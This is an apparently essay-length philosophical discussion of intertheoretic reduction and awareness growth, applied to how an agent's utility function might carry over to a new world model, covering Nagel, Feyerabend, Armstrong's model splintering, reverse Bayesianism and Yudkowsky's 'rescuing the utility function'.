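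In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend pointed out that Newton's theory, together with true statements about the Earth, implies a law that is inconsistent with Galileo's, even though no experiment of Galileo's could have distinguished the two. Deriving Galileo's law exactly would require the false premise that gravity is equally strong at different heights. Feyerabend knew of the reply that explanations may be approximate, but he thought it abandoned the central idea of Nagel's account and was too vague to replace it.

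Nagel answered in 1970 that a derivation's auxiliary assumptions could include approximations. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner had made a more definite proposal in 1967, to derive a corrected version of the old theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffner required the corrected version to predict more accurately than the original in almost all cases, to show why the original was wrong yet worked so well, and to remain strongly analogous to it. For falling bodies, the corrected law is that acceleration decreases by a fraction of 2h/R. This follows from Newton's theory to a very good approximation, and it shows that Galileo left out the effect of height and why he could not have noticed.

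Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues developed this proposal into the *generalized Nagel–Schaffner model*, which has three steps. One first derives a special version of the new theory for the conditions in question, then uses bridge laws to put it into the old theory's terms, and finally shows that the result is strongly analogous to the old theory. In the gas example, pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ is the special version, and the bridge law turns it into the gas law itself, so the third step is trivial. The third step isn't trivial in optics, where Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism to derive slightly altered versions of Augustin Fresnel's laws for reflected and refracted light.

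Critics complain that "strongly analogous" is vague. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues respond that the corrected theory must share all the essential terms of the old one and fit the evidence at least as well. They also forbid auxiliary assumptions that imply the old theory by themselves or that are foreign to the new theory's concepts. These conditions exclude the worst abuses, but someone still has to decide which terms are essential.

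The philosophers Paul Churchland, Clifford Hooker and John Bickle treat the analogy as a matter of degree. In their "New Wave" accounts, the things the old theory describes survive if the analogy is close. If it is weak, scientists eliminate them, as they did phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were supposed to release. Ronald Endicott objects that eliminating them is replacement, not reduction. Nagel was thinking of cases where the things survive when he wrote that a complete physiological explanation of headaches would not make them an illusion.

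New Wave philosophers also hoped to avoid bridge laws by building the corrected copy of the old theory entirely in the new theory's vocabulary. But to recognize a copy of thermodynamics, for example, one has to know which term in the copy stands for temperature.

### Do the terms keep their meanings?

Feyerabend also objected, more radically, that a new theory changes the meanings of the old terms. In thermodynamics, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that an ideal, reversible engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower. If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the temperatures could be 400 K and 300 K. Feyerabend argued that this definition, which is supposed to hold whatever substance the engine uses, implies the strict second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In the kinetic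 theory, a decrease is only very improbable. Feyerabend concluded that nothing in the kinetic theory is temperature in the original sense, which makes the bridge law false.

Feyerabend recommended giving up the old concept. In his view, people may use the old concept on some occasions and the new one on others, as Dai thinks they do with everyday objects and particles, but never both in the same argument. If Feyerabend is right, no agent can carry its values over to a new world model, because it would have to use both vocabularies at once to work out what an old goal implies in new terms.

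Nagel held that a science's own procedures fix the meaning of its terms, whether or not anyone reduces that science to another. The two sciences in the example also share many terms, such as "pressure" and "volume". In his 1970 reply to Feyerabend, Nagel again appealed to approximation. For temperature, the approximation is extremely good. In a litre of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the mean kinetic energy typically fluctuates by about five parts in a trillion.

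Feyerabend's two objections are also hard to combine, because Galileo's law can contradict Newton's only if "acceleration" means the same in both. Feyerabend was not inconsistent, since he claimed only that many pairs of theories have no common meanings, but he would have to argue for this separately for each term. His best case is the second law of thermodynamics. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations of it from statistical mechanics, the theory that includes the kinetic theory of gases, and judged both only partially successful.

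### One property with many realizers

Humans and octopuses can presumably both feel pain, although their brains are very different. Philosophers call such a property *multiply realizable*. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used multiple realizability to argue against reduction in the 1960s and 1970s, and Lawrence Sklar later extended the point to temperature. In helium, temperature corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the atoms, but radiation also has a temperature even though it contains no atoms.

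Fodor held that a bridge law must match each natural kind in the old theory (a property that figures in its laws) with a single natural kind in the new one. A list such as "this state in humans or that state in octopuses" is not a natural kind. Putnam objected that reduction can obscure explanations. A peg fits one hole and not another because of its shape, and a complete description of its molecules buries this reason in irrelevant detail. Elliott Sober replied that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation.

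Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues and Jeremy Butterfield (2011) deny that multiple realizability is a problem for Nagel's account. For Butterfield, reducing a theory means adding definitions to the new theory until the old one follows. A definition can list alternatives, so one can derive the laws of heat in one way for helium and in another for radiation.

Robert Batterman finds this unsatisfactory because it leaves the similarity unexplained. Some fluids and magnets behave in quantitatively the same way close to certain changes of state, and a separate derivation for each would not show why. Alexander Franklin argues that the similarity can also be explained reductively. Whether or not Franklin is right, Batterman's question arises even if every separate derivation succeeds, so it is no reason to think they fail. But a list of alternatives gives no guidance about a case that isn't on it, which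 is a practical weakness.

*Functional reduction*, which goes back to David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim, avoids this weakness by starting from what the cases have in common. It describes a property by the role it plays, then looks for whatever plays that role in a particular system. For example, part of temperature's role is to become equal in bodies that stay in contact. The piston argument shows that mean kinetic energy does this in gases, and something else may do it in other systems.

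In *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011) credit functional reduction with taking multiple realization into account. But they argue that Lewis's and Kim's version, which reduces each kind of system separately, does not reduce the old theory as a whole or preserve its scientific quality. For example, separate accounts of helium and radiation do not provide a general theory of heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually treat functional reduction as part of existing models such as Nagel's, where it can help to interpret the bridge laws.

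### What each kind of reduction is for

Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory are both still used, and they describe the same gases at different levels, but Newton's theory replaced Galileo's. In 1973 Thomas Nickles argued that no single model fits both situations.

Nickles kept Nagel's model for theories at different levels, which he called *domain-combining* reduction. It aims to explain one theory by the other and to reduce the number of things we have to believe in. When a new theory succeeds an old one in the same domain, the reduction is *domain-preserving*, and physicists recover the old theory by taking limits or by similar operations. This justifies the old theory's past success and its continued use as a convenient tool, and it can guide the search for a new theory. Physicists also use "reduce" in the opposite direction to philosophers, saying that relativity reduces to Newton's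 mechanics at low speeds where a philosopher would say that Newton's mechanics reduces to relativity.

Nickles required the operations to make physical sense. This matters when a limit involves a constant of nature. Planck's constant has a fixed value, so a physicist who lets it go to zero has to explain what real situation this represents.

The two kinds of reduction can work together. One can deduce Schaffner's corrected law, in which acceleration decreases with height, from Newton's theory, and this explains how bodies actually fall. Letting h/R (the ratio of height to the Earth's radius) go to zero then gives Galileo's constant acceleration, which shows why his law was good enough.

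When an agent replaces its world model, a limit relating the new model to the old one can show that the agent was right to rely on the old model in certain conditions. But the agent needs something like a bridge law to identify what in the new model its goal was about, because the limit doesn't show this.

### Reduction as a fact about the world

Rosaler, in *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation* (2019), argues that comparing theories with each other, as Nagel and Nickles do, is not enough to show whether a new theory covers everything the old one got right. In Rosaler's sense, an old theory reduces to a new one if the new theory can represent, at least as accurately, every real behaviour that the old theory represents well. Deductions and limits are useful ways of showing this, but they are not part of what reduction means.

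Whether a reduction of this kind holds depends on how real things behave. Galileo's and Newton's theories predict accelerations that differ by about 31 parts in a million at a height of 100 metres. If experimenters had found that the acceleration of real stones was constant over that height to within one part in a million, Galileo's theory would have had a success that Newton's could not match, even though the mathematical relation between the two theories would have been the same.

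Multiple realizability is no obstacle to reduction in this sense, since the new theory may represent temperature differently in each system as long as each representation is accurate. The claim that one theory reduces to another is still not trivial, and Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré, for example, deny that statistical mechanics covers everything that thermodynamics describes well. Rosaler's account also includes features of the world that nobody can observe directly, whereas John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim's earlier account considered only observational data.

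Rosaler also argues that reductions in physics are usually *local*, connecting two models of a single system rather than two whole theories. This would make the temperature agent's task easier, because the agent would need only a quantum model of its own region, not a derivation of all of thermodynamics from quantum physics. The model would have to contain some quantity that follows the region's real temperature at least as closely as the classical model did.

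## Stating the requirement for a utility function

We can adapt Hartmann's formula for Post's principle, S* = T(L|Q), to values. The old utility function, u₀, replaces the old theory, and the new one, u₁, replaces the new theory, L. The translation T becomes a map φ from the states of the new world model to those of the old, like the one de Blanc's program looks for. The condition Q becomes a set D of situations in which the old world model worked. For the temperature agent, D could contain every situation in which classical physics correctly predicts the thermometer reading.

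Correct predictions in D don't show that the old preferences were sound. What could count as success for a utility function is a separate problem. Even if we set that problem aside, "agree with u₀ in D" can mean several things.

### Three kinds of agreement

The strictest is *state-by-state* agreement. Every new state in D must have the same utility as the old state it corresponds to:

u₁(s) = u₀(φ(s))

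This is de Blanc's U∘φ, restricted to D.

*Ranking* agreement requires only that the agent keep its preferences between its old options. In the new model, an old option is usually a lottery. For example, making the region warm could bring about any of a huge number of quantum states, some more probable than others. If the agent used to prefer a warm region to a cold one, it must still prefer the lottery over warm states to the lottery over cold states.

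*Averaging* agreement requires the old utility of a state to equal the expected new utility of the finer states it turns out to contain:

u₀(x) = Σ P(s|x) u₁(s)

The sum covers all the new states s that φ maps to x, and P(s|x) is the probability of s given x. The rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory, in which agents assign values to descriptions at any level of detail. If a traveller gives Cardiff in the sun a value of 12 and Cardiff in the rain a value of 7, and the chance of sun is 60%, then Cardiff is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10. Jeffrey's rule relates the values an agent holds at one time. The correspondence requirement adds that the average must equal the value the agent gave x before it knew of the finer states.

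State-by-state agreement implies averaging agreement, since averaging equal numbers gives the same number. Averaging agreement implies ranking agreement. Ranking agreement also implies averaging agreement if the old options include all gambles on old states, because two utility functions that rank every gamble alike can differ only by a positive affine transformation. If the options include only outcomes that are certain, ranking agreement is weaker, and the new utility function could be the traveller's squared scale.

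A reader of de Blanc's paper gave an example where the kind of agreement matters. An agent believes the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. Then it discovers there are really 100 positions, ten for each old one. With state-by-state agreement, the new utility function is a staircase. The agent gains nothing by moving from position 40 to position 49, then gains a whole unit from the next step. The reader thought the agent would probably prefer a smooth slope, such as u₁(x) = x/10 − 0.45, which satisfies averaging agreement exactly. For example, positions 40 to 49 have utilities from 3.55 to 4.45, with an average of 4. Another reader answered that de Blanc's φ gives probabilities, which can change gradually from one position to the next, so U∘φ need not have jumps either.

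### Fixing the scale

As v/c goes to zero, relativistic kinetic energy tends to Newton's ½mv². A similar limiting requirement for utility functions, that u₁ tends to u₀, has no meaning until we fix the scale.

The traveller's utility function, u₀, assigns 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. Multiplying u₀ by a positive number λ doesn't change which city the traveller prefers or which lotteries they accept. But as λ shrinks towards 0, all three utilities tend to 0, which is the utility function of someone who doesn't care where they go. Two utility functions can also be numerically close but represent opposite preferences. For example, 0.001u₀ and −0.001u₀ never differ by more than 0.002.

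To fix the scale, choose an outcome w and a better outcome b, and give them the utilities 0 and 1:

û(x) = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change û. For an outcome x between w and b, û(x) is the chance of b in the lottery that is exactly as good as x, like the 3/4 for Bangkok. The limiting requirement is now that û₁ tends to û₀ for every outcome in D, after averaging over finer states where necessary. An observer could check this by offering the agent lotteries.

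The method works only if both outcomes exist in both world models and the agent still prefers b to w. If the agent has become indifferent between them, the formula divides by zero. If its preferences have reversed, the result is misleading, because u and −u give the same û. We therefore have to assume that at least one old preference has survived before we can ask how well the others have.

The size of a disagreement also depends on which two outcomes we use to fix the scale. Suppose the traveller's utilities change to 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff. If Amsterdam and Cardiff fix the scale, Bangkok's utility has fallen from 0.75 to 0.375. If Amsterdam and Bangkok fix it, Bangkok's utility is unchanged and Cardiff's has risen from about 1.33 to 2.67. The choice doesn't affect whether û₁ tends to û₀ for each outcome, as long as u₀ assigns different utilities to the two chosen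 outcomes. But it can affect whether the two functions agree to within, say, 1%. This problem doesn't arise for kinetic energy, because changing the unit doesn't change the percentage error.

### A state that splits in two

Suppose an art collector has never heard of forgery. The collector assigns a utility of 10 to owning a painting with a certain artist's signature (X) and 8 to owning a certain sculpture (Y). Two other outcomes, which do not change, fix the scale. The collector then learns that only 70% of the signed paintings are genuine. X now splits into owning a genuine painting (X₁) and owning a forgery (X₂).

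Averaging agreement requires that

0.7u₁(X₁) + 0.3u₁(X₂) = 10

Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Here are three of them.

| Genuine painting (X₁) | Forgery (X₂) | Genuine painting or sculpture? | Forgery or sculpture? | Expected utility if the collector can check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Painting | Painting | 10 |
| 13 | 3 | Painting | Sculpture | 11.5 |
| 4 | 24 | Sculpture | Painting | 12.8 |

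A collector with the first pair of values cares only about how the paintings look. One with the second pair prefers genuine paintings, and one with the third prefers forgeries, because they find forgers more interesting than artists. All three prefer an unexamined painting to the sculpture, just as before. They behave differently only when they can find out whether a painting is genuine. An expert's opinion is worth nothing to the first, up to 1.5 to the second and up to 2.8 to the third. We can't tell from the old preferences which of them is the true successor, because the old collector never faced a choice that depended on the difference.

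We could try to narrow the choice by demanding more agreement. Suppose the collector has always bought from two dealers and valued their signed paintings equally. It turns out that 70% of one dealer's paintings are genuine but only 50% of the other's. If the new values must agree with the old ones at both dealers, then

0.7u₁(X₁) + 0.3u₁(X₂) = 10

0.5u₁(X₁) + 0.5u₁(X₂) = 10

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.2(u₁(X₁) − u₁(X₂)) = 0, so a genuine painting and a forgery must both be worth 10. The proof works for any two different proportions p and q, since subtraction gives (p − q)(u₁(X₁) − u₁(X₂)) = 0. With the second dealer added, the utilities must agree in each state, not only on average, so the collector cannot care whether a painting is forged.

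If X splits into n kinds, it takes n mixtures to have this effect, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. If the values must agree only to within 0.1, the collector's values for genuine paintings and forgeries can differ by up to 0.2/|p − q|. This limit is 1 for the two dealers, but it would be 20 if their proportions of genuine paintings were 70% and 69%.

With one mixture, the requirement leaves the new values open, and with two it prevents the agent from caring about the new distinction. Neither result is satisfactory. The collector could object to the second equation by arguing that 10 was only ever the right value for a typical signed painting. But the collector would then be deciding which of the old valuations to keep, which the requirement was supposed to settle.

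### Models that splinter

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has studied the same problem under the name *model splintering*. In one of Armstrong's examples, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike but van der Waals' law distinguishes between them, so "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splinters into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. For one mole of gas in a one-litre container at 300 K, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar. Van der Waals' law predicts about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. In a 25-litre container, all three predictions agree to within about half a percent.

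Values can also splinter. People once valued honor as a single thing, but the concept has since broken up into several more specific ideas, and it is unclear how much each should matter to someone who valued honor. Physicists can measure how far carbon dioxide departs from the ideal gas law, but we have no comparable measurement for deciding how to divide the value of honor among these ideas.

In Armstrong's account, a model consists of a set of features, a range of environments in which it is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A new model *refines* an old one if every old environment corresponds to at least one new environment and the new model predicts at least as well. Forgetting the new features turns a corresponding new environment back into the old one. Armstrong calls a new reward function a *refactoring* of the old one if the two give the same reward in every state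 where the old model applied.

Even this strict condition leaves many utility functions possible, because a new model usually covers new environments. Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a factory sorts red cubes from blue eggs. If an agent's goal is to have as many red objects as possible, then in the factory it gets the same total by counting red objects, counting cubes, or taking any weighted average of the two counts. The totals differ once a blue cube appears. A new distinction is not a problem by itself. If some of the cubes turn out to be reddish-purple, the agent can count both shades and continue as before.

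Some refactorings are absurd, such as "count all the red objects except the one that arrived this morning", which also agrees with everything the agent valued before today. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, roughly the simple ones, and says that a reward function splinters when it has none or more than one. But simplicity depends on the features the model uses to describe the world. A rule that is short in terms of temperature may be long in terms of deviation from a standard temperature.

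The order of discovery also matters. If the agent leaves the factory knowing only about colour, the natural way to extend its goal is to count red objects everywhere, and that goal is already settled when it later learns about shape. If it learns about colour and shape together, it could equally well count cubes. Armstrong recommends going back to the model in which the agent first acquired its goal, since otherwise an early guess will look like an established value. Where a goal has splintered, an AI system should act cautiously or ask people what they want.

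### Growing awareness

Economists and philosophers have studied a related problem for beliefs. In standard Bayesian theory, an agent learns by ruling out possibilities and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The theory does not cover *growing awareness*, the decision theorists' term for when an agent thinks of a new possibility. The economists Karni and Vierø made the most influential proposal in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2013.

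Karni and Vierø build the possible states of the world from the acts and consequences an agent knows about. A state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the four original states splits in two. Their examples of new consequences include syphilis, which Europeans did not know was a risk of sex before the discovery of the New World.

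At each level of awareness, the agent obeys five standard axioms. It can rank all its options consistently. No option is infinitely better or worse than another. Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order. Replacing a lottery with a better one, in states the agent considers possible, makes an act better. And the agent is not indifferent between everything. Together these axioms imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. Three more connect its preferences before and after a discovery:

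- *Invariant risk preferences*: the agent ranks lotteries over the consequences it already knew about in the same order as before.
- *Awareness consistency*: after the discovery of a new consequence, if two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it did when it knew only the old states.
- *Projection consistency*: after the discovery of a new act, the agent treats the group of new states that an old state has split into as it treated the old state.

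Karni and Vierø prove that such an agent keeps the ratios between its old probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, its old utilities. Suppose it assigns three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then discovers a fourth state and assigns it 0.1. The old probabilities must shrink to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If the agent then ruled out the fourth state, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original numbers, which is why the theory is called "reverse Bayesianism". With a slightly different consistency axiom, the same result holds when the agent learns that a state it had thought impossible is possible. The theory does not determine how probable the new state is. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either.

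Karni and Vierø's theory preserves utilities because it assumes invariant risk preferences, which is itself a correspondence requirement on values. This axiom requires the old and new rankings to agree, including on gambles, but it applies only to consequences that appear on both the old list and the new one. In their model, states can split but consequences can't. If owning a signed painting is a consequence, it no longer appears on the list after the discovery of forgery. The axiom then doesn't constrain the value of a genuine painting, the value of a forgery, or the average of the two.

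Later versions of the theory relax some of these limits. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new consequence to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, lets an agent's awareness of outcomes become finer as well as more complete. In Dietrich's theory, the utilities of outcomes that the change doesn't affect undergo an affine transformation. This condition covers the sculpture but not an outcome that has split, since the change affects that outcome.

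### Counterexamples to keeping the old proportions

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley defends a more general rule. When people become aware of possibilities incompatible with the ones they had considered, they should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), Mahtani objects with two cases that have the same form but seem to need different answers.

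In the first case, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in a flat where his landlord also lives. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you give 0.2 to the singer being another tenant, it seems right to lower the other two to 0.4 each. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that tails always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.3.

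You can't keep all the old proportions in either case. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability, and if they still do, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero. The same problem arises with "lion" and "tails". In the flat case, the proportion between the probabilities that Bob is singing and that the landlord is singing should stay the same. In the coin case, the proportion between the probabilities of heads and tails should stay the same. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases.

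Values raise the same difficulty. To the old collector, "a signed painting" and "a painting by this artist" described the same objects, and both were worth 10. After the discovery of forgery, they can't both be worth 10 unless forgeries are too. If the value belongs to the signed paintings, averaging agreement is correct. If it belongs to the artist's own work, a genuine painting is still worth 10 and a forgery may be worth nothing. A signed painting of unknown origin is then worth only 7, and the collector should now prefer the sculpture. That change in preference is reasonable, but it violates all three kinds of agreement.

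Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Discovering another tenant would astonish you in a flat you know well, but would hardly surprise you on a first visit to a large shared house. These dispositions determine how your beliefs should change. A collector could likewise have been disposed all along to care about forgery. That would make one successor correct, but the evidence for it would be the collector's dispositions, not u₀.

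Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from Mahtani's cases. Roussos divides awareness growth into two stages, in which people first revise the set of possibilities they are aware of and then extend their beliefs to the revised set. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. For values, the first stage would include deciding which new possibilities count as versions of X, which is the role of φ.

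Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give other counterexamples, in which a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. These do not depend on two descriptions that used to coincide. Nineteenth-century physicists could consider whether all observers would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving. Once they knew of special relativity, they had reason to think this much more likely relative to the alternative. In another example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house and suspect an affair, until someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair then becomes less likely compared with an innocent friendship.

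A defender of the rule could reply that the old propositions have changed meaning, so no old proportions are left to preserve. This is close to Feyerabend's view of temperature. Mahtani warns that if every gain in awareness produced new propositions, the rule would have no content, and neither would a requirement on values, for the same reason.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a more cautious rule, on which probabilities should stay the same conditional on the possibilities you already knew about. This seems right for the physicists, whose probabilities would stay the same conditional on Newton's theory. But the rule fails for Mahtani's coin. Before you knew about Stonehenge, you were aware of only heads and the lion, and the lion had a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the probability of the lion given that one of those two comes up is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Steele and Stefánsson conclude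 that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows, because a new possibility can change how any of the old ones are related.

In the later book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given but defend a rule for preferences. If you expect to become more aware but not to change in any other way, you should not predict that your preference between two options will reverse. Someone who prefers the beach to staying at home, but predicts that they will prefer staying at home once they have thought of more kinds of weather, would pay now to stop their better-informed later self from choosing. The rule does not apply to experiences that transform a person's fundamental values.

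This is much weaker than a correspondence requirement, because it restricts only what an agent may predict. A collector who expects to learn something about signed paintings, without knowing what, might think their value equally likely to rise to 13 or fall to 7. The average is still 10, so the collector should prefer the paintings to the sculpture for now. If their value then falls to 7, the preference may reverse without breaking the rule. But the collector can average the two values only if the possible future utility functions share a scale, so the outcomes that fix the scale must survive every discovery the collector considers possible.

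## When a valued thing turns out to be made of something else

The old collector's preferences could not show whether the collector cared about signatures or the artist. A bridge law might do better, because it identifies what an old term refers to in the new theory. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on rescuing the utility function relies on this idea.

### The warmth example

Yudkowsky models the rescue on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must reproduce familiar observations. Sun-centred astronomy, for example, still explains why the Sun appears to rise and set. Yudkowsky argues that a new theory of what things are made of should likewise leave our values unchanged by default.

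Imagine that people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm rather than merely to feel warm. Then scientists prove that heat is the kinetic energy of particles moving at random. When people picture particles bouncing around, they feel none of the affection they have for a warm fire. Some despair because they decide that warmth was only ever an illusion, produced when fast particles excite our nerves.

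Yudkowsky thinks their mistake is about value, since they have the physics right. The claim that "there is really no such thing as heat" amounts to the view that warmth is worth valuing only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe, though it sounds like one more discovery. People who learn that a sock is just woven threads don't conclude that they are barefoot. It is harder to accept that heat is made of something else because our emotions are attached to an inborn picture of the world in which warmth has no parts. Yudkowsky advises imagining warmth whenever we imagine fast-moving particles, so that the old feelings go with the new description.

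When X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Someone who prefers a warm summer to a cold winter will still prefer it after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. Yudkowsky calls this rule a starting point that other considerations may change.

### The premise that physics does not supply

We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. People value warmth.
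2. Warmth consists of disordered kinetic energy.
3. If X consists of Y, people should by default value Y as they valued X.
4. So people should by default value disordered kinetic energy.

The first premise is a fact about people, and physicists established the second. The third is a claim about what people should value, and no experiment on gases could support it.

Physicists can at least say exactly what warmth in a gas corresponds to, and the precision matters. It is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules' disordered motion. The motion has to be disordered because the energy that warms a litre of water by 1°C, about 4,200 joules, could instead set the whole litre moving at about 330 km/h without making it any warmer. The mean matters rather than the total because rooms are not airtight, so a fire that warms a room from 10°C to 20°C drives out about 3% of the air. The pressure stays the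 same, and so does the total kinetic energy of the molecules in the room, but those that remain have more energy on average. Someone who valued the total would therefore have no reason to light the fire.

The third premise is still needed even when the bridge law is exact, because wanting or valuing something, unlike standing next to it, depends on how a person thinks of it. Oedipus wanted to marry the queen of Thebes but not his mother, although Jocasta was both. Similarly, even if warmth in a gas is a high mean kinetic energy, someone can value the warmth without valuing the kinetic energy.

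People can value a thing itself, whatever it turns out to be, or they can value it *under a description*, only insofar as it fits that description. Those who valued warmth itself can accept the conclusion without changing their values, because they valued molecular motion all along without knowing it. Those who valued warmth as a basic quality of the universe have learned that nothing fits that description. The bridge law is true for both groups, but applying it to their values requires a further premise about how they valued warmth.

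### Fires, ovens and chili peppers

Warmth can still survive the discovery that it is made of something else if it is described by what it does. Anything that plays the role of temperature would then count as warmth, including the radiation inside a hot oven with all the air pumped out.

Yudkowsky adds a harder case, in which people have always lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as a single valued "warmth". Physically, the two have little in common, but peppers contain capsaicin, which opens the same receptors on our nerve cells as temperatures above about 43°C.

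Here are four things that people might have valued when they valued warmth, and what each would lead them to value now.

| What they valued | Warm air | Radiation in an airless oven | The heat of chili peppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever warmth in air consists of | Yes | No | No |
| Whatever plays the role of temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whatever makes people feel hot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A basic quality with no parts | No | No | No |

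Before the discovery, all four kinds of people would have lit a fire on a cold night, so their behaviour didn't show how they differed. The physics in the table is the same for all of them.

Yudkowsky's default for the peppers is that both kinds of heat keep their value. But he accepts that people might reasonably change how they feel about one of them once they know how different the two are. The rescue is then more complicated, and it is less obvious which physical properties should inherit the value.

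Even if both keep their value, people have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Their new utility function might be aT + bS, where T is the room's temperature and S is the peppers' strength, and they need to know the ratio of a to b. Gas and radiation don't raise this problem, because they exchange energy until they reach the same temperature, which gives them a common scale. Peppers and fires have no common scale except how hot they feel. People could use that scale, and their old choices between peppers and fires may even reveal the ratio. But these people wanted the world to be warm, whatever they felt, and they have just learned that how hot something feels is a measure of their own nerves' response.

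Multiple realizability is a more serious problem for values than for science. Physicists can derive the laws of heat separately for gases and for radiation without having to choose between the derivations, but an agent has to trade one realizer of a value off against another whenever it can't have both.

### Two consistent ways to respond

Suppose people know exactly what warmth is but are still unsure whether to care about it. Yudkowsky considers two ways to settle the matter. They could erase every feeling about warmth, or they could come to feel about kinetic energy as they used to feel about warmth. Yudkowsky concedes that both outcomes are *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent in either state doesn't want to leave it. An agent that doesn't value warmth will be as unmoved by arguments for it as we are by arguments for filling the universe with paperclips. The two agents also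 make the same predictions about every thermometer. The undecided people therefore can't use consistency or evidence about heat to choose which agent to become.

Yudkowsky therefore addresses his argument to the undecided and appeals to intuitions they already have. His main appeal is that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere isn't very sensible. An agent like that has no preferences at all, and few people would choose to become one. But this works only against giving up every value at once. Someone who stops caring about warmth but still cares about friends, music and justice has a usable utility function with one fewer term.

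Second, we had no right to expect the universe to match our inborn picture of it at the lowest level. If we valued heat only as a fundamental part of the world, we were bound to be disappointed. That is a good reason to adopt a less demanding value if we can, but it doesn't show that we never held the demanding one, since people do sometimes want things that cannot exist.

Yudkowsky also suggests asking what you would have thought if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it. Children who learn early that heat is molecular motion still like warm rooms. The test helps remove the effects of shock, but it is less useful when growing up with the knowledge would have shaped the values, as with the peppers. Spanish speakers grow up with separate words for the two kinds of heat, *picante* and *caliente*, and may never have had a single value that covered both.

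The word "should" in the third premise raises its own problem. Many people feel that rightness is a basic property of acts, so on Yudkowsky's view our idea of what we should do needs rescuing too. We then have to use the unrescued idea to argue that we should rescue it. Yudkowsky admits that one could call this circular but prefers to call it self-consistent, since people who complete the rescue will still approve of it afterwards. That is true, but people who had given up the idea of "should" wouldn't disapprove of having done so.

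The case for the rescue is strongest where the new thing does everything the old one did. Molecular motion melts ice, spreads from hot things to cold ones and makes our fingers tingle, so it would be odd to call it a lesser substitute for heat. Yudkowsky chose heat partly because we can easily see how motion could add up to it. According to *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, writers on the subject typically choose examples where how people would want to resolve the crisis is fairly obvious. Yudkowsky's real concern is with happiness, moral responsibility and rightness, for which we often don't yet know the bridge law.

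Yudkowsky observes that if the link between heat and motion is hard to picture, it can feel like a mysterious "bridging law" that attaches a separate quality of heat to the motion. He thinks the argument for the rescue should still apply. It does if heat is the motion and we merely find that hard to imagine. But if heat really were a separate quality that always accompanied the motion, the second premise would be false, and the motion would be only a sign of what we valued. Physicists have settled the question for heat, but philosophers still disagree about whether pain is a state of the brain or something that accompanies one.

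### Selective nihilism

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai doubts that there is always something to rescue. Dai argues that many people dislike moral arbitrariness and so will accept only a principled translation. If none exists, nihilism may be a reasonable response, and Dai thinks people dismiss it too quickly.

Selfishness shows how much a translation might have to contain. In our everyday model of the world, one object is labeled "self", and to be selfish we need only treat that object differently from the rest. An agent whose model contains only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it is made of. For now, people can avoid the problem by keeping the everyday model. Dai expects this to stop working if people ever have vast numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

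The disagreement is sharper over a value that Yudkowsky seemed to have given up. In *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity*, Yudkowsky claimed that modern physics makes it obvious that a person would survive *uploading*, the transfer of a mind to a computer. Part of the argument is that particles of the same kind have no individual identities, so it makes no sense to ask whether a later body contains the same electrons.

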